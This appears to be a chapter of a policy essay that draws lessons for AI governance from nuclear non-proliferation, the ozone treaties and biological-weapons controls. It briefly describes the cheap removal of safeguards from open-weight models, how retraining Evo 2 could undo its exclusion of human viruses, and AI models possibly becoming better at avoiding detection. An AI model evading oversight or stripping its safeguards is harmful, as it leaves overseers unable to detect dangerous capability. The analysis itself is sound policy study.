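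Comparison with Kennedy's figures exaggerates the achievement somewhat, because he was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. But several countries with the means to build a bomb, including Sweden, West Germany and Japan, never did, and hardly anyone in 1963 could have counted on that.

It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty achieved, because states that don't want nuclear weapons give up little by joining. Members would therefore build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join treaties in general. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nobody can observe that inclination directly, so the correction depends on the quality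 of their estimate, but the result is evidence that the treaty itself reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

Other explanations have support too. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek a bomb. Nicholas Miller argued in the same year that from the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions deterred states that depended on American trade and aid. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces.

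These causes worked together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. West Germany joined the NPT under American pressure and with American protection, and the treaty gave Washington a standard to hold other countries to. An AI regime that copied only the treaty and the inspectorate might therefore not get the same result. Someone would also have to give countries a reason to do without their own frontier AI, such as access to another country's models and protection against an AI-assisted attack.

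Alliances also complicate the bargain. The United States has promised to defend Japan and Germany, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which gives them less reason to build their own. The treaty's success in limiting the number of nuclear powers therefore depends partly on an arsenal that it commits the United States to negotiate away.

### The arsenals that remained

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the total had fallen to 12,187 by January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The United States and Russia owned almost 86% of the total. Nielsen calculates that there are still enough warheads to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people.

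The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. China's arsenal grew from around 600 to 620, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces.

Most of the long decline in nuclear arsenals came as the Cold War ended and the two superpowers had less reason to fear each other. Treaties helped a good deal by making the cuts visible and harder to reverse. But while the rivalry was still strong, treaties mostly redirected it. For example, a 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, and both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile.

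New START, the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each, and its expiry ended more than 50 years of limits, according to Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump declined, and his administration asked for a new agreement that would include China. The two governments have also stopped issuing declarations about their forces, so outsiders now know less about them.

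Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons together in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in the leaders' statement. According to Trump, China says it would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads, which he called "a hard thing". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the United States is not negotiating limits with either Russia or China.

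Some useful arrangements have outlived the treaty. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European think tank ECFR, notes that the United States and Russia still warn each other of missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to reassure Russia about the American military alert. China has almost no such agreements with the United States. These measures don't reduce anyone's arsenal, but they make a rival less likely to misread an accident. They are probably the part of the nuclear regime that the United States and China could copy most quickly for AI.

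NPT members continue to quarrel over the promise to disarm. They review the treaty about every five years, and the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The immediate cause was a sentence about Iran, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, also report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even while accusing one another over tests and arsenals. In an AI regime, two leading powers might likewise cooperate to preserve a privilege they share, despite their rivalry.

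### Staying out and walking away

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and each built its weapons with a particular enemy in mind. India had lost a war to China two years before China's first nuclear test. Pakistan began its programme in earnest after losing a war to India, and India's 1974 test gave it another reason to continue. The treaty offered Pakistan no protection from India, which had not joined.

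North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and the following year it announced that it would leave. The treaty requires a withdrawing member to give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Other members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the dispute has made no practical difference.

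Iran is still a member, but inspectors cannot do most of their work there. Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites damaged by Israeli and US bombing in June 2025. In November 2026, it told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами* puts the unverified stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile isotope. The IAEA's working figure is 25 kilograms per bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but have not done so for seventeen months.

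On 12 November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the government to consider leaving the treaty. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it also ended much of the inspection and strengthened the argument for having one. The "Protective Actions" in the MIRI draft could backfire in the same way. After an attack on its data centres, the target might have stronger reasons to race and fewer inspectors watching.

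### Arkhipov and Petrov

Two of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War had little to do with how many countries owned nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the captain seems to have thought war might have begun. According to later accounts, he wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

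On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as rocket flames. Nielsen writes that Petrov chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. That slightly overstates his role, because he controlled no missiles and his superiors might have doubted the warning themselves.

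The NPT had been in force for thirteen years by 1983, when Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a Soviet satellite warning of an American missile attack was real. The treaty was working as written. It allowed the Soviet Union to have nuclear weapons and did not provide for inspections of its warning satellites. Petrov would have faced the same decision even if every country had complied fully.

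### What fewer owners are worth

Defenders of the regime can reply that having fewer owners is a large gain. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and the 20 that Kennedy feared would form 190. Most pairs aren't enemies, but each new owner also has warning systems that can fail and weapons that someone can steal. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear states might instead bring more peace, because each would be afraid to attack the others. His argument assumes that every owner keeps its weapons under firm control, and the record of the two most experienced owners casts doubt on that.

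Preventing more states from getting nuclear weapons does most to reduce the chance that any are used. It does less to reduce the danger to civilisation, because the United States and Russia hold most of the warheads and would still hold them even if many more states had a few dozen each. Preventing a twentieth nuclear state is well worth doing, but the largest possible war would remain about as destructive.

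Inspections can also weaken a state's motive for building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued sensitive nuclear work under military rule, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991. Once each could see that the other was not building a bomb, it had less reason to want one. They had already begun to reconcile under civilian governments, so inspections supported the change in their relations but didn't cause it. This works when a state fears what its neighbour might be hiding, but not when the neighbour has tested a bomb and intends to keep it.

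For AI, the value of limiting ownership depends on the danger. A regime like the NPT could help a great deal against misuse by terrorists or small states, because the risk falls with each owner removed. But it would not prevent a race between two remaining owners, or stop a single owner from losing control of its model. To reduce those dangers, a regime would have to bind the leading powers themselves, as Baruch's plan would have done, and they would have to accept it while they were still rivals.

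## The ozone layer: a success, a substitute and an amendment

The ozone regime is the best case for governing one problem at a time. It has nearly eliminated the chemicals it was written to control, whereas nuclear treaties left the largest arsenals in place.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the main cause of damage to the ozone layer. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they were cheap, didn't burn and weren't toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on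 the Montreal Protocol, and every UN member has since joined.

### How the Protocol works

The Protocol limits each country's production and consumption of the chemicals it controls, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials therefore have to monitor factories and ports rather than millions of refrigerators.

The first schedule only required rich countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the century. As the evidence worsened, the parties agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out by 2000. In November 1992 they moved the date to 1996, and that change took effect in September 1993. They could act this quickly because the treaty lets them tighten the limits on a listed chemical without negotiating a new one. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the change binds all parties, including those that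 voted against it. An AI regime would need a similar way to adjust its compute limit, but under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could block a lasting change.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1987 text covered two groups of chemicals, and the current version, in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has schedules for ten.

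Members of the treaty may not trade the listed chemicals with non-members, or import products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would lose both suppliers and customers, and its losses would grow as more countries joined. Members hardly ever had to carry out this threat, but the economist Scott Barrett credits it with solving the usual problem of environmental treaties, that a country can enjoy the benefits without sharing the costs.

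Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply. China and India still held out for money, and in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund is now under strain. The treaty's technical panel estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The total is 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate.

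Separate panels advise the parties on the atmosphere, on the effects of ozone loss, and on technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can tell negotiators which uses already have alternatives and which, like asthma inhalers in the 1990s, need more time.

### The chemicals are nearly gone, but the hole is not

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because the most common CFCs last about 50 to 100 years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by a third since about 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. It also cites the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, which projected that ozone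 will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. A news report, ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), says researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The hole would have been roughly 10 to 20% larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

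Air samples can also reveal violations without anyone knowing in advance which factories to inspect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that countries had supposedly stopped making, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists later used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

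This check depends on having enough instruments. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. The parties discussed new stations in November but could not agree on arrangements for host countries.

The rules exempt ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because very little was expected to leak. Reimann et al. (2026) find that emissions are typically 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in their reference case, and that feedstock use is rising. If this continues, ozone at middle latitudes could recover about seven years late. Regulators of AI could make a similar mistake by exempting models that companies use only internally, on the assumption that those models won't get out.

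The treaty doesn't cover some threats to the ozone layer. Campaigners quoted in KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* mention nitrous oxide, much of which comes from fertiliser, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) adds debris from spacecraft. These threats may slow the recovery, but they don't undo what the Protocol has achieved.

### The replacement that warmed the climate

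People still wanted refrigeration and air conditioning after the ban on CFCs, so manufacturers tried several substitutes in turn.

| Refrigerant | Ozone destroyed per tonne (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per tonne over 100 years (CO₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Less than 1 |

HCFCs mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, so they do much less damage than CFCs. The Protocol first allowed them as a stopgap and then scheduled them for phase-out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat.

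The switch still helped the climate, because a tonne of HFC-134a causes about an eighth of the warming of the CFC-12 it replaced. The problem was that HFC use kept growing as more people bought air conditioners and HFCs replaced the older chemicals. By 2016, it was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), fast enough to double every five to seven years. Without new limits, HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

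This did not surprise governments. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, already listed HFCs as greenhouse gases. But under the ozone treaty, governments judged chemicals by their effect on ozone, and by that standard HFCs were an excellent replacement.

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the treaty. HFCs were the first chemicals in the treaty that don't themselves deplete ozone. Rich countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India and the Gulf states must cut them by 85% by 2047. Governments could use the existing fund, reporting system and panels, so they did not have to build a second regime.

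The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent emissions by 2050, which would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The 2022 assessment gave a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C for 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). These estimates are relative to a world without controls, and the EU and others had begun to restrict HFCs before 2016, so the amendment isn't responsible for the whole difference. Still, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified by November 2026.

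Manufacturers are now moving to chemicals such as HFO-1234yf, which hardly warm the climate but break down into trifluoroacetic acid. The acid stays in water for a very long time, and scientists disagree about how harmful it is at present levels. The parties may eventually have to deal with these substitutes as well.

Chemists call this pattern "regrettable substitution", and it also happens with weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the great navies competed in cruisers instead. A 1930 treaty limited cruisers too, but Japan left the system a few years later. The Kigali Amendment shows that parties can amend a treaty to repair the damage from a substitute, but only if they still want to cooperate when they notice the damage.

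A limit on training compute would encourage substitution, because people would still want capable AI. Developers might let smaller models run for longer, or train specialised models that stay below the threshold, including models for biology. Inspectors who looked only for large training runs could regard these as harmless, much as ozone regulators once regarded HFCs. Governments took 19 years to get from listing HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol to adopting the Kigali Amendment, and the delay caused extra warming. If anyone could copy a dangerous model, governments might be unable to correct a similar mistake.

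### A benefit nobody planned

By getting rid of CFCs, which are very strong greenhouse gases, the Protocol also slowed climate change, although that was not its purpose.

Paul Young and colleagues identified a further benefit in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (*Nature*, 2021). Ultraviolet light damages plants, and damaged plants take up less carbon dioxide. The researchers linked models of the ozone layer, the climate, plant damage and the carbon cycle to compare a world with the Protocol with one in which ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3% a year. Nobody knows exactly how strongly ultraviolet light stunts plants, so they tried a range of strengths.

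Without the Protocol, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. The atmosphere would have contained an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide, enough to add 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. The CFCs themselves would have trapped enough heat to add about 1.7°C, for a total of roughly 2.5°C.

That total depends on an extreme comparison, in which the chemicals increase by 3% a year, or about 28-fold between 1987 and 2100, even as skin cancer soars and harvests fail. Governments would surely have reacted eventually, and the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The study is better evidence that the benefit exists than of its exact size. Even so, it suggests that a regime for one danger can also reduce others.

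### Most treaties do worse

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) studied how well treaties work in general. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

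Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended, while those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. An enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed able to improve these less effective treaties, so Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise governments to include one.

The finding fits the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that used trade restrictions as its penalty. Such penalties may also explain why trade treaties do better. If one country raises a tariff illegally, its partner can raise one in return, so cheating quickly becomes expensive. A country that jails its dissidents in breach of a human rights treaty rarely faces a comparable penalty.

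There are good reasons not to apply the average directly to AI. The treaties that researchers have measured are not a random sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. As with the NPT, a treaty's effect is hard to separate from the intentions of the states that chose to join. When every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol, there are no non-members to compare with members. A treaty meant to prevent a rare catastrophe can also work for decades without producing a measurable difference. Some specialists are more optimistic about environmental treaties. In 2011, Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young compared two databases of expert judgements and concluded that environmental regimes do make a difference, although experts' scores are more subjective than measured outcomes.

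Even the Montreal Protocol may owe some of its success to favourable circumstances. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than the treaty required, as self-interest would predict. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. It estimated the benefits at more than a trillion dollars even if no other country joined, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. The treaty probably mattered more later, when it had to achieve a complete phase-out and bring in poorer countries for which the bargain was less attractive.

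### What AI shares with CFCs, and what it lacks

AI development is concentrated in a few companies, as CFC production was. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and a handful of firms now train the most capable models on chips from even fewer suppliers. A ban on selling advanced chips to non-members could work like the Protocol's trade rule if all the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines took part. Better algorithms would gradually weaken the ban by reducing the number of chips needed to train a capable model.

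AI also has scientific panels. The *International AI Safety Report* collects the evidence, and the UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to set up a panel of its own. But ozone scientists had largely agreed on the cause of the hole by 1988, while AI researchers still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A panel can only report that disagreement until the evidence to resolve it exists.

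A more serious difference is that AI has no cheap substitute. Refrigerator owners didn't care which gas kept their food cold, so DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell replacements instead. Not all of the replacements were ready in 1987, and the prospect of a ban helped to create a market for them, so the lack of AI substitutes today is not a reason to give up on them. Specialised systems could provide some of what people want from general ones, such as new drugs or better weather forecasts. But if a company or an army wants a system that can outthink its rivals, no safer product could replace it, because that ability is what makes the system dangerous.

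No one can yet measure the danger from AI as scientists measure ozone. Satellites and balloons measure how thick the layer is, and the concentration of chlorine shows whether the rules are working. Governments signed the Protocol before measurements had settled what caused the hole, but they could see the hole and check afterwards whether their cuts had reduced the chlorine. AI incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are warnings, but a fall in the number reported could mean that models had become safer, that companies had stopped reporting, or that models had become better at avoiding detection.

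Countries' incentives would also be different for AI. The United States stood to gain from giving up CFCs even if it acted alone, but a country that stopped developing AI alone would fear falling behind its rivals, and would still face most of the danger if they continued.

The ozone example fits some AI rules better than others. A biology company can usually do its work with a model that refuses to help design a pathogen, so a rule requiring such refusals leaves it with a good substitute. A halt to superintelligence would require states to give up something that has no substitute, so the Montreal Protocol is a much weaker precedent for it.

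## Engineered pathogens: a danger that AI rules reach only in part

A rule that AI models must refuse to help design pathogens would interfere little with most biologists' work, so states could agree on it more easily than on a halt to superintelligence development. But it would stop only attackers who need a model's help. States and cults were making biological weapons, or trying to, decades before AI could assist them.

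### From intention to harm

An attacker who wants to cause an epidemic has to acquire knowledge, choose a design, obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and release the result. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. AI can help with several of these steps, but AI rules have little effect on some of them.

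| Stage | How AI could help | What an AI rule could do | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Gathers and explains scattered research | Require models to refuse; restrict the release of model weights | Limits on publishing dangerous findings |
| Design | Proposes new genetic sequences | Control who can use biological models and their training data | Review of risky research |
| Materials | Little, though it may make an order look harmless | Little | Checks on DNA orders and customers |
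| Laboratory skill | Answers questions, finds mistakes, runs some equipment | Require refusals; supervise AI-run laboratories | Licences for laboratories, vetting of staff |
| Release | Little | Almost nothing | Police work, disease surveillance, vaccines |

Guerra's team at RAND, an American research organisation, recommends defences at every stage, because an attacker may get past any one of them. She thinks safeguards in AI models might stop a lone actor but would not slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme. Such a state might still hold back if it expected others to detect an attack early and trace it.

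Even against a lone actor, the safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. RAND tested several models whose weights anyone can download and found them nearly as capable as the frontier models, with safeguards that were easy and cheap to remove. A global regime could forbid developers to release more such models, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

### What a laboratory trial found

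The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

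Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

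The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of ingredients, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker could work with others, hire an expert or take longer than eight weeks. Five beginners succeeded with the internet alone, so even they did not need AI, although making a weapon would take much more than producing a harmless virus.

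Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. This weakens the conclusion, drawn by some readers, that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials, but only 29 started the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%, though the others might have failed even with a good plan. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find that the models help more.

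Machines may also take over some of the laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. GPT-5 used it to test more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the ingredients for making a protein by about 40%.

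Developers became more cautious before the trial's results were out. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. These judgements depend mostly on the companies' own tests, though outsiders have begun to check them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*). SecureBio calls this the first external review of its kind.

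### Would compute limits catch biological models?

Biological models matter here as well as chatbots. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) also discusses these models, which produce genetic sequences instead of text. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could lead to treatments for infections that resist antibiotics.

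The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. As a result, the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. Nielsen considers this safeguard flimsy, because anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further on the missing viruses. Its developers warn that such training "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure". There are also good commercial reasons to do it, since gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and avoid the immune system. To cause a pandemic, someone would still have to build the retrained model's designs and find out whether they work.

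A limit on training compute would catch few models of this kind. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (adjustable number in the model) for each unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters, took about 10²³. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The larger one is above the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴, but the draft allows exceptions for specialised systems, and a biological model with obvious medical uses would be a natural candidate for one.

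Regulators could set a lower training-compute threshold for biological models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, no longer in force, set the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10²⁶ for other models. Even the lower threshold would have missed many useful systems, because a fairly small model can design new viruses if someone trains it further on good biological data, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains.

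That further training takes very little compute. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be more helpful with pandemic agents. At $2 an hour, $500 buys 250 hours on an H100 chip, enough for about 9 × 10²⁰ operations if the chip runs efficiently. This is less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports.

Rules about data and users suit biological models better than rules about compute. Guerra favours managed access, in which qualified researchers can use powerful tools and sensitive data but the public cannot. Scientists already handle some human genome data this way to protect privacy. An AI regime could require the same for the riskiest biological models, but its officials would need to assess biological risks as well as measure compute.

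### Weapons that needed no AI

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the nerve-gas attacks in Japan, shows what a determined group could and couldn't do in the 1990s. It recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them educated and some scientifically trained. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders, who had been predicting the apocalypse, began trying to start it. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people, though that figure reflects the quantity of poison and not the cult's ability to deliver it. The cult's attacks killed more than 20 people and injured thousands.

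Nielsen counts the biological programme among the cult's successes, which seems too generous. The cult released bacteria and toxins several times, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. It had money, people, laboratories and the will to kill, but lacked the competence in biology that a capable AI adviser might have supplied.

States have had the competence to make biological weapons. The Hindustan Times recounts that an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The authorities blamed bad meat, but investigators later found that the victims had been along a line downwind of a military plant, which had accidentally released the bacteria. The plant belonged to a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

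A single trained person can also be dangerous. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. Decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before a trial and some experts doubt the evidence. An AI model's refusal to help would not have stopped someone with that training.

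Some dangers might not involve an attacker. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things consistently use one of them. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists had been working on some of the basic components out of curiosity. In December 2024, a group of them warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and several members gave up their own work towards mirror life.

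The warning gives some support to Ćirković's idea that people can map dangerous inventions and avoid them, because the researchers acted before anyone had built mirror bacteria. However, their restraint is voluntary, and it was easier because mirror bacteria offered no state an obvious military advantage. An AI regime could slow research towards mirror life by restricting the most capable research systems, but it would not stop a laboratory that continued by ordinary methods.

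### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons since 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, expanded its programme after signing. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation only in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. States exchange voluntary reports about their laboratories, and a support unit of about four people helps with the paperwork. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has around 500 staff and sends inspectors to factories. A state that suspects a violation of the biological convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022,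 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the council rejected its proposal for an inquiry.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a verification protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheating and would learn the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. McBride and Thierer make much the same objection to inspections of AI companies.

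The objection has some force because biology is hard to inspect. The convention bans biological agents according to their purpose, and a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Inspectors also cannot keep accounts of bacteria as the IAEA does of plutonium, because bacteria multiply. Still, inspections would have made the Soviet programme harder to hide. Thousands of people worked in it at large sites, and foreign scientists who visited some of those sites in 1991 quickly became suspicious.

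Even a strong AI treaty would leave this gap open. Chip inspectors might know more about a country's data centres than anyone knows about its weapons laboratories.

### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, a fairly small number of companies can stop an attacker at one stage, when the attacker orders DNA. Scientists usually order the DNA they need from a supplier, which can compare the sequence with known pathogens and check who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between a digital design and its physical form.

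Most screening has been voluntary. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to make screening compulsory (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

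Biden's order on AI led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which tied screening to federal research funding. The drafters of an AI regime can therefore include measures outside AI, but those measures may be revoked or replaced along with the regime. Trump revoked Biden's order, and in 2025 he also ordered a replacement for the framework.

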